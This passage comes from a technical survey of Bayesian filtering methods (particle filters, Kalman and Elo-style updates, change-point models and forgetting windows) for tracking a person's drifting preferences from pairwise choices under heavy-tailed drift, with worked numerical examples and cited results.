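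Collapse was slower when all components shared one random noise scale, as in the multivariate Cauchy distribution. Occasionally that scale is huge, and the readings then contain almost no information and leave the weights nearly equal. In all these simulations the noise had heavy tails and the state did not, which is the reverse of the diner's case, so the results give no direct evidence about heavy-tailed drift.

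The variance rule can be wrong for comparisons with heavy-tailed drift. Suppose the particles' utility differences follow a Cauchy distribution centred on zero. Either answer then has a probability of 1/2 in advance, so the ESS after one comparison is at least about N/2, by the bound N p̂, which doesn't depend on the dimension. But the variance rule implies that no number of particles would be enough, because the log-probability of a choice falls in proportion to the utility difference on the unfavourable side and therefore has infinite variance.

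In high dimensions, the filter can fail over a series of answers. Suppose dishes have 20 features, and each component of θ is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The diner answers 20 comparisons, each between two dishes that differ in a single feature, with a new feature every time. Each answer is predicted at 0.5 and rules out half of the starting particles, so only about one in a million agrees with all 20. With 1,000 particles and resampling after every answer, the ESS at first stays at about N/2 or higher. But after ten answers, nearly all the particles descend from a single starting value, so they agree on the other ten features, apart from recent drift. The filter is then confident about ten tastes the diner has not yet been asked about, and it is wrong about roughly half of them.

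Using a separate filter for each feature would avoid weight collapse here but, like using separate grids, is only an approximation once questions involve trade-offs between features. Collapse is also less of a problem when a few features account for most of the uncertainty, because the effective dimension is then low.

Cauchy drift helps such a filter recover from wrong values, but less so as the number of components grows. With independent steps of scale 0.1, the chance that no component moves by more than 1 in a given step is 94% for one component, 52% for ten and 27% for twenty. With more components, a particle that makes a useful jump in one is therefore more likely to also jump away from a good value in another.

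Simultaneous jumps in several components are much harder to find. If the diner's tastes for heat and for salt both rise by 4 and the steps are independent, about 6 particles in 100,000 make both jumps in the same step. Under the standard multivariate Cauchy distribution, about 2 in 1,000 do. The number of particles needed therefore depends on which changes the modeller wants to catch quickly. With independent steps, a filter with 1,000 particles will usually find a jump in one taste immediately, but it will have to find a joint change one taste at a time.

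## How can fewer particles do the same work?

A bootstrap filter moves its particles without using the new answer, so it may need many of them to find a joint change in two tastes. Adding particles helps, but computing time grows in proportion to their number. A program can also manage with fewer particles by using the answer to guide the moves, calculating part of the belief exactly, or waiting for later answers.

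### Moving particles after seeing the answer

Wigren, Murray and Lindsten (2018), in *Improving the particle filter in high dimensions using conjugate artificial process noise*, give the general rule. A filter may draw new values from any proposal that can reach every value the drift can reach. If the proposal has density g, moving a particle from θ_(t−1) to θ_t multiplies its weight by

q(θ_t − θ_(t−1)) P(y_t | θ_t) / g(θ_t | θ_(t−1), y_t).

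The bootstrap filter is the case g = q, where the weight factor reduces to P(y_t | θ_t). The locally optimal proposal is the drift distribution conditional on the new answer. Its factor is P(y_t | θ_(t−1)), the probability of the answer given the particle's old value. No other proposal based on the old value and the new answer gives less variable weights. The factor doesn't depend on the particle's new value, so the program can resample first and then move only the particles it keeps. Johannes and Polson (2006) use this order in *Exact Particle Filtering and Parameter Learning*.

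Wigren and colleagues warn that the required integral rarely has a formula. For a comparison this is only a small obstacle, because the integral depends only on the old utility difference and the scale of its drift, so its values can be stored in a table. To sample from the proposal, the program draws a drift step, keeps it with the probability of the observed answer at the new value, and otherwise draws again. In harder models, the auxiliary particle filter, which Pitt and Shephard introduced in 1999, uses a rough estimate of the integral. It resamples the particles according to this estimate, moves them, and then divides each particle's weight by the estimate used to resample it.

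How much this helps depends on how informative the data are. Suppose all the particles are at 0 before a Cauchy step of scale 0.1. The table shows the effective sample size (ESS) after one observation.

| Observation | ESS, bootstrap | ESS, locally optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison with feature difference 1 | 95% of N | 100% of N |
| Direct reading of 0, noise standard deviation 0.01 | 11% of N | 100% of N |
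| Direct reading of 4, same noise | 0.007% of N | 100% of N |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, so the proposal has little to use. If the answer had probability p given the old value, conditioning on it can raise the density of any new value by a factor of at most 1/p. In the earlier example, where the diner's θ jumps from 0 to 4 and about 8 of 1,000 particles follow, a locally optimal proposal would move about 16 there. It also can't equalize weights that differ because the old values gave the answer different probabilities, which is usually the main source of unequal weights with comparisons.

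The gain is large when an answer is very surprising. If all 1,000 particles are at 10 and the diner picks the milder dish, about 3 blind steps land below 0. With the locally optimal proposal, about 890 do, and all have the same weight. Drawing each particle from this proposal takes about 300 tries, but such answers are rare. If the model is right, the average over both possible answers is two tries per particle.

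Wigren and colleagues tested the opposite situation, with precise readings. Their state had ten components, and they observed five of them with a noise variance one hundredth of the drift variance. The bootstrap filter with 1,000 particles collapsed. They then added artificial Gaussian noise to the model after each drift step, which let them use the optimal proposal for the added noise. At some levels of artificial noise, the filter did almost as well as the exact Kalman filter, but too much biased the estimates.

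### Proposals need heavy tails too

Replacing the Cauchy steps with Gaussian ones aimed at a likely region would give the weights infinite variance, although they would still correct for the change on average. The variance depends on the integral of q²/g, where q is the Cauchy density and g is the Gaussian density. Because q falls off like a power and g falls off like e^(−x²/2), the integrand grows without limit.

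Suppose the drift is Cauchy with scale 0.1 and the proposal is a standard Gaussian. Before multiplying by the likelihood of the answer, a particle that doesn't move gets a weight of 8, one that moves by 5 gets about 860, and one that moves by 6 gets about 145,000. The proposal produces a step beyond ±5 only once in 1.7 million draws, but one in 79 of the diner's steps is that large. With 1,000 particles, the filter will almost never draw such a step. Its ESS stays near a quarter of N, so it doesn't show that the large jumps are missing.

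Mixing in some ordinary drift steps solves this. If the program draws 90% of the particles from the Gaussian and 10% from the Cauchy drift, and uses the density of the whole mixture as g, then g is at least 0.1q everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Its drawback is that some draws land in unlikely places. The bootstrap and locally optimal proposals don't need the mixture, because their weights are probabilities and can't exceed 1.

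### Sampling only the size of the step

A Student-t step is a Gaussian step with a random variance. To draw one with k degrees of freedom and scale γ, the program draws r from an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters equal to k/2, then draws a Gaussian step with variance γ²r. For Cauchy steps, r = 1/u², where u is a standard Gaussian. This r is below 2.2 half of the time, but it exceeds 100,000 about once in 400 draws.

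Once r is known, the rest is Gaussian and can be calculated. Each particle therefore stores a mean m and a variance V instead of a single value of θ. For each drift step, the program draws only r and widens the variance to

P = V + γ²r.

The filter's belief is a weighted mixture of N Gaussians. In the running example, about 20 of 1,000 particles draw a step with a standard deviation above 4. Each covers a range of possible new tastes in both directions, while a bootstrap particle covers a single point.

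Rao-Blackwellisation means calculating part of the belief exactly and sampling only the rest. When a Kalman filter does the exact calculation, as it can with numerical readings, the method is called a mixture Kalman filter.

The advantage grows with the number of features. In the earlier example with 20 features, resampling left nearly all the particles with the same values for tastes the diner hadn't yet been asked about. A Gaussian particle can still represent uncertainty about those tastes, and it stores correlations between tastes after questions that trade one feature against another. Under independent Cauchy steps, each component has its own r, so about 4 particles in 10,000 draw a standard deviation above 4 for both heat and salt. Under the standard multivariate Cauchy distribution, all components share one r, and the figure is 2 in 100.

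Kitagawa tested Rao-Blackwellisation on models with Gaussian noise of unknown variance, using particles to track the variances and Kalman filters to estimate the rest of the state. For a trend in Japanese plastics production, with one unknown variance, an ordinary particle smoother with 100,000 particles had an error of 0.085 and took 20 seconds. The Rao-Blackwellised version had an error of 0.044 with 1,000 particles and took 0.08 seconds.

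On a seasonal model with 13 linear components and three unknown variances, the method again needed only about a hundredth of the particles but saved no time, because every particle needed its own 13-dimensional Kalman filter. Kitagawa therefore added a two-step approximation. The program first estimates the variances over the whole series, then takes 11 percentiles of their distribution at each time and runs one Kalman smoother for each percentile. With 10,000 particles, this cut the time from 328 seconds to 16, and the smoothing error rose only from 0.083 to 0.088.

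The two-step method probably wouldn't suit Cauchy drift. Kitagawa's variances change slowly, so following one percentile through time gives a plausible history. With Cauchy drift, r is drawn again at every step, so a history that takes the 95th percentile every time would contain far too many large steps.

### Making a logistic answer fit

After a comparison, a particle's belief is a Gaussian times a logistic curve, which is no longer Gaussian. A second random variable fixes this. For a utility difference z,

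σ(z) = ½ e^(z/2) ∫ e^(−vz²/2) f(v) dv,

where f is the density of a Pólya-Gamma variable with parameters 1 and 0. This is a positive random variable with mean 1/4, equal to an infinite weighted sum of exponential variables:

v = (1/2π²) Σ_j E_j/(j − ½)², for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where each E_j is an independent exponential draw with mean 1. For a fixed v, the factor e^(z/2 − vz²/2) is a Gaussian curve in z with centre 1/(2v) and variance 1/v. At v = 1/4, choosing the hotter dish has the same effect as a direct reading of +2 with noise variance 4.

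One update for a feature difference of 1 works as follows, where s = 1 if the diner picked the hotter dish and s = −1 otherwise.

1. Draw r and set P = V + γ²r.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by A = ∫ σ(sθ) N(θ; m, P) dθ, the probability it gave to this answer. This is a one-dimensional integral, which the program can compute numerically or look up.
3. Draw a trial value θ* from N(m, P) and keep it with probability σ(sθ*), otherwise try again. Then draw v from the Pólya-Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and θ*, whose density is proportional to e^(−vθ*²/2) f(v), and discard θ*.
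4. Replace V by P/(1 + vP) and m by (m + sP/2)/(1 + vP).

Resampling works as before. Suppose a particle has m = 0 and V = 1, γ is 0.1, and the program draws r = 2. Then P = 1.02 and A = 0.5. If the diner picks the hotter dish and v is 0.25, the new mean is 0.41 and the new variance is 0.81.

It is tempting to skip the integral by drawing v directly from f. The weight then has the formula

½ (1 + vP)^(−1/2) exp[(sm/2 + P/8 − vm²/2)/(1 + vP)].

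This is correct on average, but its weights have infinite variance, as with the Gaussian proposal. The expected squared weight grows exponentially with P, and Student-t drift gives P a power-law tail. For example, a particle with m = 0 and P = 1,000 has an A of 0.5, but its weight is 0.05 if v = 0.25, 42 if v = 0.02, and about 13,000 if v = 0.01. Values of v as low as 0.01 come up about once in a million draws. The four steps above avoid this problem because A never exceeds 1.

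With several features, each comparison still has only one v, because the answer depends on a single utility difference. The mean and variance become a vector and a matrix, so the work per particle grows with the square of the number of features. The program should still report quantiles, because any finite mixture of Gaussians has a mean, even when the exact posterior under Cauchy drift has none.

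### Tests with heavy-tailed steps

Johannes and Polson use random variances for both the drift and the observation noise, so that either can follow a Student-t distribution. Their particles store single values instead of Gaussians. For each particle, the program draws both variances, resamples according to how well the old value and these variances predict the new reading, and then draws the new value from its exact Gaussian distribution. They call the filter exact because it samples directly from the belief implied by the previous set of particles, but using finitely many particles still introduces error.

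The printed weight formula for this model leaves out the random variance of the drift. Code that used it would select particles without regard to whether they had drawn a large step. The correct Gaussian weight uses the sum of the two variances, each multiplied by its own random factor.

They tested the filter on 300 simulated readings with 5 degrees of freedom in both places, using 5,000 particles and estimating the model's constants at the same time. They report that the true values always lay between the 5% and 95% quantiles. A well-calibrated 90% band should miss about 30 of 300 values, so this isn't clearly a success. They ran no rival filter, so the test doesn't show how many particles the method saves.

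*State Estimation with Stable Errors and Whisker Particles* (McCulloch, 2021) provides a direct comparison. It uses stable distributions, a family whose tails get heavier as the exponent α falls, with the Gaussian at α = 2 and the Cauchy at α = 1. The drift and the noise in the readings had the same α, and the drift had a quarter of the noise's scale.

His filter adds "whisker" particles outside the range of the existing ones. A quarter of the particles come from a distribution centred on the new reading, and each is weighted by the small probability of its region under the current belief. If the next readings confirm a jump, some particles are already near the new value. The table gives the mean absolute error at α = 1.1, averaged over 1,000 simulated series of 100 readings.

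| Particles | Bootstrap | Auxiliary | Whisker | Mixture Kalman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.80 | 17.53 | 1.90 | 6.46 |
| 1,000 | 11.33 | 11.25 | 2.18 | 4.71 |
| 10,000 | 6.53 | 6.15 | 2.03 | 1.89 |
| 100,000 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 2.11 | not run |

With 100 particles, the whisker filter did about as well as the bootstrap filter with 100,000. Even though numerical readings are far more informative than choices, the auxiliary filter barely improved on the bootstrap, because it can only resample existing particles, and after a large jump none of them are close to the new parameter value. At α = 1.9, where large jumps are rare, all the methods had errors between 0.57 and 0.61.

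Some of the averages depend heavily on a few bad runs. The bootstrap filter's worst error with 100 particles was 2,334, compared with 124 for the whisker filter. McCulloch also tried drawing half of the particles around the new reading, but he prefers a quarter, which was slightly more accurate in most cases. He advises against drawing all of them there, because the ESS then occasionally fell to about 1.

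He rejects the mixture Kalman filter because it was about 35 times slower at 10,000 particles. But he attributes most of the delay to simulating skewed stable noise, which a comparison doesn't involve, so the slowdown is weak evidence against the Pólya-Gamma version. The whisker method is harder to apply to choices. The program can use a reading of 50 to decide where to place extra particles, but a choice of the hotter dish only indicates which direction is more likely.

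### More draws, and more even ones

A program that has no reading to guide its particles can still explore more widely by trying several drift steps per particle. Kitagawa (2024), in *Emperical Study on the Effect of Multi-Sampling in the Prediction Step*, drew up to ten steps from each particle, weighted all the results, and resampled back to the original number. He used the same 500 readings with jumps as in his earlier particle-filter study. These are his results for Cauchy drift.

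| Particles kept | Steps per particle | Filtering error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.86 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ten steps cut the error by 72%, compared with 27% under Gaussian drift. But using ten times as many particles took about the same time and gave a much smaller error, so the method has little value for filtering.

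Taking several steps per particle is useful for smoothing, where the program must also copy each particle's stored history. With 10,000 particles and histories of 100 readings, taking ten steps per particle raised the time from 1.3 to 4.7 seconds, whereas using 100,000 particles took 18 seconds. The extra steps don't use more memory for histories. Kitagawa found that two to six steps per particle made smoothing more efficient.

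He also tried stratified sampling, dividing the drift distribution into equally probable slices and drawing one step per particle from each slice. It made little difference. With 1,000 particles and ten steps each, the error was 1.30 instead of 1.35.

This is probably because he stratified within each particle. In the running example, with 1,000 particles and ten steps each, about 80 of the 10,000 steps exceed 4. The standard deviation of this number across runs is 8.9 with independent draws and 8.6 with his slices. Dividing the drift distribution into N slices across all the particles controls the number of jumps much better. With 1,000 particles and one step each, 7 or 8 steps always exceed 4, compared with 8 give or take 3 for independent draws. With 100 particles, the chance that no step exceeds 4 falls from 45% to 20%.

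McCulloch stratifies across particles in this way and assigns the steps to them in random order. He uses the middle of each slice instead of a random point in it. With 100 particles and Cauchy steps of scale 0.1, the largest step would always be about 6.4, whereas random points within the slices would keep the full tail. He also gave the bootstrap and auxiliary filters stratified draws, so his results don't show how much the stratification contributed.

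With several components, quasi-random sequences do a similar job. Their points fill a cube more evenly than independent draws. This advantage usually shrinks as the number of components grows, and the sequences can't make up for a proposal that leaves out large jumps.

### Waiting for later answers

Even an exact filter can't detect a jump from one ordinary answer. Suppose the diner's θ was known to be 0, took one Cauchy step of scale 0.1, and then stayed constant. The diner picks the hotter dish every time. The table shows the exact probability that the step was larger than +1.

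| Answers since the step | Probability that θ rose by more than 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 10 | 89% |

A program can judge the step much better if it waits for ten more answers first. This is fixed-lag smoothing, in which the program estimates θ_t from the answers up to time t + L. It is useful for dating a change in taste, or for confirming one before taking a costly action that depends on it.

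The simplest version of smoothing resamples each particle's stored past values, so fewer distinct values remain as the lag grows. Backward smoothing avoids this by storing the particles from every time step, then working back from the end and reweighting each particle by how likely it was to move to the values that later proved probable. It compares every pair of particles from adjacent time steps, so the computation grows with the square of the number of particles.

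*Backward Smoothing versus Fixed-Lag Smoothing in Particle Filters* (Kitagawa, 2026) compares the two methods on the same 500 readings. It appears to use a Cauchy distribution truncated at ±10 for heavy-tailed drift.

| Method | Particles | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 1,000 | 2.82 | 10 |
| Fixed lag | 10,000 | 1.40 | 1.8 |
| Backward | 10,000 | 0.21 | 1,027 |
| Fixed lag | 100,000 | 0.14 | 52 |

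Backward smoothing was more accurate than fixed-lag smoothing with the same number of particles. But fixed-lag smoothing was so much faster that, with ten times as many particles, it gave a smaller error in less time. The reference answer for the Cauchy case came from a fixed-lag smoother with ten million particles, so the comparison may slightly favour that method.

Shortcuts can reduce the computation needed for backward smoothing, but they work poorly with heavy tails. Under Gaussian drift, a particle can only have come from nearby, so the program can ignore distant particles and use a small sample of the rest. With 10,000 particles, Kitagawa used a neighbourhood of radius 0.43 for Gaussian drift and 7.9 for truncated Cauchy drift. The larger neighbourhood covers nearly every particle. Using only 100 of the 10,000 particles raised the error from 0.18 to 0.32 in the Gaussian case and from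 0.25 to 2.13 in the Cauchy case.

The best lag was also longer for Cauchy drift, at 93 readings with a million particles, compared with 43 for Gaussian drift. Comparisons are less informative than these readings, especially when θ is large, so they may need even longer lags.

### Moving copies apart

A Markov chain Monte Carlo move can separate the duplicate particles that resampling leaves, without changing the distribution they represent. The program proposes a small random change to a particle, computes the ratio of the posterior density at the new value to that at the old value, and accepts the change with probability equal to that ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.

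The gain is small under Cauchy drift, which separates the copies anyway, but should be larger for Kitagawa's mixture of no change and a wide Gaussian. With the mixture, the move has to shift the particle's whole history since its last jump, and the ratio includes every answer since then. If all the comparisons have the same feature difference, the program only needs to store two counts to compute that ratio.

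Suppose a particle jumped from 0 to 3, and the diner has since picked the hotter dish 18 times and the milder one twice. If the wide Gaussian has variance 4, the ratio for a move from 3 to 2 is 2.9, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move 35% of the time. A few such moves spread the copies over the plausible values around 2.

Johannes and Polson suggest a similar optional step, in which their filter redraws the random variances once the new value is known. This step also restores variety among particles that are already in roughly the right region. But small moves rarely take a particle to a distant value, so the filter still depends on heavy-tailed proposals to find a large jump.

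## When is a Gaussian belief or a forgetting rule good enough?

A Gaussian filter stores only a mean and a covariance for the utility parameter. With four features, that takes 14 numbers, whereas a fine grid needs billions of cells. The filter assumes that the belief is a single Gaussian, which can be badly wrong after a jump. A forgetting rule is simpler still, because it gives old answers less weight instead of modelling the drift.

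### The extended Kalman update

Suppose the last belief about one weight θ is Gaussian with mean m and variance V. Drift with step variance γ² increases the variance to P = V + γ². The diner then answers a comparison with feature difference Δ. Let p = σ(mΔ) be the probability that the diner chooses the first option if θ equals m.

As a function of θ, the log-probability of the answer has slope (y − p)Δ at m and curvature −p(1 − p)Δ². Keeping only these two terms turns it into a parabola. The log of a Gaussian is also a parabola, so the sum of the two describes a new Gaussian:

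V_new = P / (1 + p(1 − p)Δ²P),

m_new = m + V_new Δ (y − p).

Duffield and colleagues use this version of the extended Kalman filter. Each update moves the mean by the product of the prediction error y − p, the feature difference and the remaining variance. With several features, P is a matrix that also records the correlations between the weights.

Moment matching instead computes the exact mean and variance of the Gaussian times the logistic curve, then replaces that product with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. The table lists each method's mean, followed by its standard deviation, for one answer with Δ = 1.

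| Belief before the answer | Choice | Extended Kalman | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 1 | hotter | 0.40 ± 0.89 | 0.41 ± 0.91 |
| 0 ± 5 | hotter | 1.7 ± 1.9 | 3.8 ± 3.3 |
| 4 ± 2 | milder | 0.3 ± 1.9 | 1.2 ± 1.6 |

When the belief is narrow, moment matching and the extended Kalman filter nearly agree. When it is wide, the extended Kalman filter is inaccurate because it assumes that the curvature at the mean holds everywhere. In the second row, it treats one answer as strong evidence about the size of θ, although a hotter choice only makes negative values unlikely. In the third row, it moves the mean too far. Moment matching is therefore safer for the first few answers and after a long gap.

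### TrueSkill and Elo

With a logistic curve, moment matching needs a one-dimensional numerical integral. TrueSkill, a rating system for online games that Herbrich and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids the integral by using the Gaussian cumulative curve Φ as its choice rule. Then

∫ N(θ; m, P) Φ(θ) dθ = Φ(m/√(1 + P)),

and the new mean and variance also have formulas. A later version, TrueSkill2, lets skills drift.

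The Elo system, best known from chess, stores only one number per player. For a diner with Δ = 1, its rule would be

m_new = m + K(y − σ(m)).

The Elo update is the extended Kalman update with the variance frozen at K. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) derives Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill from a single approximate Kalman filter. The filter can keep a full covariance matrix, one variance per player (as in Glicko and TrueSkill), or one variance shared by all players.

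The international chess federation sets K at 10, 20 or 40 rating points depending on a player's experience, a rough substitute for tracking each player's variance. These values are about 0.06, 0.12 and 0.23 on the log-odds scale.

### Tennis, football and chess

Sports skills, like preferences, change over time and can be observed only through comparisons. Duffield and colleagues fitted several methods to three years of results in women's tennis, English football and chess, then predicted the following year's results. They used 1,000 particles for the particle filter and 500 skill levels for the grid.

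The table gives the log loss on the test year. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result), so lower is better. Guessing 50% for every tennis match would score 0.693. Football and chess also have draws, which made up 22% of results in football and 65% in chess.

| Method | Tennis | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo (with a rule for draws where needed) | 0.636 | 0.973 | 1.001 |
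| Glicko | 0.636 | – | – |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TrueSkill2 | 0.668 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Particle filter | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Grid filter | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

The extended Kalman filter had the lowest loss in tennis and chess and was within 0.004 of the best method in football. A gap of 0.004 means the better method assigned about 0.4% more probability per match to the actual results. Elo did as well as the others in tennis but clearly worse in chess.

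TrueSkill2 did badly only in tennis. Duffield and colleagues suspect this was because of how it estimated the model's two constants, the initial spread of skills and the drift rate. When they plotted the likelihood of the tennis results over these constants, they found that the Gaussian approximation had distorted it, and the search for the best values missed the maximum that the particle and grid filters found.

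This explanation is incomplete, because the extended Kalman filter also uses a Gaussian approximation and had the best score. Duffield and colleagues left it off the map on the grounds that it resembles TrueSkill2 in every step except filtering. The choice rule alone can't explain the gap either. TrueSkill2 used Φ and the extended Kalman filter used the logistic curve, but the particle and grid filters also used Φ and did well. Their paper notes that moment matching tends to be more robust than linearisation for yes-or-no data, so a single poor tennis score is weak evidence against moment matching.

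In football, richer data helped more than a better filter. When Duffield and colleagues modelled the number of goals instead of only the result, the loss fell to between 0.950 and 0.954. The equivalent for the diner is asking how much more they would pay.

The near-tie doesn't extend to jumps. The skills in the continuous models followed a Gaussian random walk, and those on the grid moved between neighbouring levels, so none of the methods could represent a heavy-tailed step. Real players' skills can jump when they get injured or change coaches, but averaging the loss over all matches hides slow recovery. If one match in fifty followed a jump and a filter's loss was 0.2 higher on each of those, its average loss would rise by only 0.004. All the methods also stored each player's skill separately, so the comparison can't measure what is missed by ignoring correlations between players' skills.

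### Kalman updates for a neural reward model

A linear utility function has a few weights, but a neural network that predicts rewards has thousands, and its full covariance matrix would have millions of entries. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) therefore run the extended Kalman filter on only 200 combinations of the network's parameters. They first train the network on eight labelled comparisons and record how its parameters move. The main directions of that movement define the 200 combinations, and the filter updates their mean and covariance after each new answer.

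The filter was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task between short stretches of robot or maze behaviour. Over the course of learning, it predicted held-out comparisons better than three of four rival methods: an ensemble of five networks, dropout and a Laplace approximation. Its lead over the fourth, a Markov chain sampler for the network's last layer, was not significant (p = 0.064). The filter took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for the sampler. Much of the time saved came from using each answer once, while the rivals retrained on all earlier answers every time. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones didn't significantly improve the filter's results.

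Most of the labels came from a simulated annotator with a fixed reward function, so the main tests did not include drift. The filter adds a drift variance of 0.0001 per answer, but over 60 answers this totals less than a tenth of the initial variance of 0.07. Zhou and Biyik report that much larger values kept the network from learning at all. Their suggestion that the method would adapt well to changing data therefore remains untested.

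The noise in a yes-or-no answer has variance p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain. Their update replaces this variance with a constant, 0.07, partly to allow for mislabelled comparisons. If they used p(1 − p), their formula would be the same as the one above. Because they use a constant, the filter almost ignores surprising answers when its prediction is nearly certain, which would matter after a jump.

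Suppose a filter for a single weight has mean 8 and variance 4 before the diner picks the milder dish. The update above moves the mean to 4.0, close to the exact value of 4.2. With a constant noise variance of 0.07, the mean moves by only 0.02. The network could still learn about the change from comparisons where its prediction is less certain.

### How a Gaussian filter follows a jump

A Gaussian filter can't use Cauchy drift directly, because the prediction step adds the variance of the drift and a Cauchy step has no variance. The modeller has to choose a finite value instead. Suppose the filter for the running example uses a step variance of 0.01. While θ stays near 0, each answer adds 1/4 to the precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance. The variance settles where this gain balances the drift:

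1/V = 1/(V + 0.01) + 1/4, which gives V ≈ 0.195.

If θ now jumps to 4, the first hotter choice moves the mean by 0.195 × 0.5, or about 0.1. Later steps are smaller, because hotter choices become less surprising as the mean rises. After 10 hotter choices in a row, the mean is only 0.8. It reaches about 2 after 40, 3.3 after 100 and 4 after about 150. A real diner with θ = 4 would probably pick a milder dish or two along the way, which would slow the mean further.

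At a mean of 2, the filter predicts a hotter choice with probability 88%, while the true probability is 98%. That may be good enough to recommend a dish, but the estimated strength of the taste is half the true value.

The filter follows jumps in the other direction much faster. When its mean has been at 4 for a long time, the variance has grown to about 0.75 because few answers have been informative, so a single milder choice moves the mean down by about 0.7.

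No fixed step variance suits both the quiet periods and the jumps, because a larger variance speeds up recovery but makes the estimate noisier. If the modeller cuts off the Cauchy steps at ±10, their variance is 0.63, and each answer then moves the mean by about 0.65 near 0. But if θ stays at 0, the estimate fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the smaller step variance.

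### Responding to surprise

The filter can instead widen its belief only when the answers suggest a jump. Take the earlier mixture model in which θ usually stays the same but, with a small probability h before each answer, takes a fresh value from the first prior. Let Z be the probability that the current belief gave to the observed answer, and Z_0 the probability that the first prior would have given it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that θ has just changed is

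g = hZ_0 / (hZ_0 + (1 − h)Z).

The exact new belief is a mixture, with weight g on the prior updated by this one answer and weight 1 − g on the old belief updated in the usual way. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) call the ratio Z_0/Z the Bayes factor surprise in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*. When the ratio is large, the learner relies less on what it learned before.

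This works well when a confident prediction fails. Suppose h is 1%, the prior is symmetric around zero, and the diner picks the milder dish when the belief is tightly concentrated at 10. The surprise ratio is about 11,000, and g is 99%. If the model assumes that the diner picks at random in 2% of meals, the ratio falls to 50 and g falls to 34%.

A jump away from indifference produces no surprise. If the belief is centred on 0 when θ jumps to 4, the diner's next hotter choice has a probability of 50% under both the old belief and the prior, so the ratio is 1 and g equals h. Each further hotter choice is even less surprising because the old belief shifts upwards. Any rule that uses one answer at a time will miss such a jump, however large.

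Change-point models solve this by tracking several possible dates for the last jump. For each date, they keep a separate belief based only on the answers since then, and the probability that the date is correct. Suppose θ was known to be 0, h is 1%, and a jump draws a new value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. After five hotter choices in a row, the probability that θ has jumped is about 16%. After ten, it is about 80%, and the overall mean is about 3, while the single Gaussian filter's mean is still 0.8.

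Each answer adds another possible date for the last change, so a program usually keeps only the most probable ones. With 20 dates, it does the computation of 20 Gaussian filters, which is still small. Duran-Martin and colleagues (2024) organise many such methods in a framework called BONE (Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments). The modeller chooses an observation model, a hidden variable such as the time since the last change, a rule for how a change resets the belief, and algorithms for updating the belief and the probabilities of the hidden variable. Discounting, resets and change-point detection are different choices within this framework.

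Robust filters address the opposite problem, in which one strange answer moves the estimate too much. In the earlier example with mean 8 and variance 4, allowing for 2% random choices means a milder choice shifts the mean by about 0.15 instead of 4. The drawback, as with the particle filter, is a slower response to a real change of taste.

A robust choice rule can also make the extended Kalman formula give a negative variance. Szczecinski and Tihon assume that the log-probability of the answer is concave in θ, meaning that it never curves upwards, but it sometimes does when the rule allows for random choices. At a mean of 4.6, after a milder choice, the formula gives a negative variance whenever P exceeds about 4.2. Moment matching always gives a positive variance.

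### Discounts and windows

The simplest way to handle change is to let old answers count for less. A discount factor w between 0 and 1 multiplies the log-probability of an answer from k comparisons ago by w^k. A sliding window instead gives the last L answers full weight and drops the rest.

Discounting is closely related to drift. Multiplying the log of a Gaussian belief by w leaves its mean unchanged and divides its variance by w, so the prediction step becomes P = V/w instead of P = V + γ². When each answer adds precision q, the variance settles at (1 − w)/q. For θ near 0, q is 1/4, so a discount of 0.95 gives a variance of 0.20, almost the same as the variance under drift with γ² = 0.01. A filter with this discount has a memory of roughly 20 answers.

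Under steady Gaussian drift near 0, a suitable discount or Elo with K around 0.2 loses almost no accuracy. A window is slightly less accurate. With a step variance of 0.01, the best window is about 35 answers long and has a typical error of 0.48, compared with 0.44 for the Kalman filter.

The equivalence fails in two cases. At θ = 4, where answers carry little information, the discounted variance settles at 2.8, compared with 0.75 under drift. The difference is larger for features that recent questions haven't covered. If the diner answers 100 questions about heat, a discount of 0.95 multiplies the variance of the weight on price by about 170, even though nothing suggests that the weight has changed, whereas Gaussian drift would add only 1 to the variance.

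Forgetting rules have also been used to train language models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies an exponential discount to older comparisons in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### How long should the window be?

A short window leaves too few answers, and a long one includes answers that are out of date. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, bound the average error of a preference estimate based on the last L observations:

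error ≤ A/√L + √2 ρ(L + 1)/2.

The first term is the sampling error, where A measures how noisy the observations are. The second is the error from staleness. The model's preference weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so no two sets of weights can be more than √2 apart. At each step the weights move a fraction ρ of the way towards a target, so they move by at most √2ρ. The average age of the observations in the window is (L + 1)/2.

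Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives the best window:

L = (A/(√2ρ))^(2/3).

For A = 1 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 17.

| Window length | Sampling error | Staleness | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Bui and Huynh give a simpler rule for the window length, (A/ρ)^(2/3), up to a constant factor. Here the rule gives 21.5. Using that length raises the bound by only about 1%, so the exact length isn't critical. If drift is ten times slower, the best window is 4.6 times longer, or about 79.

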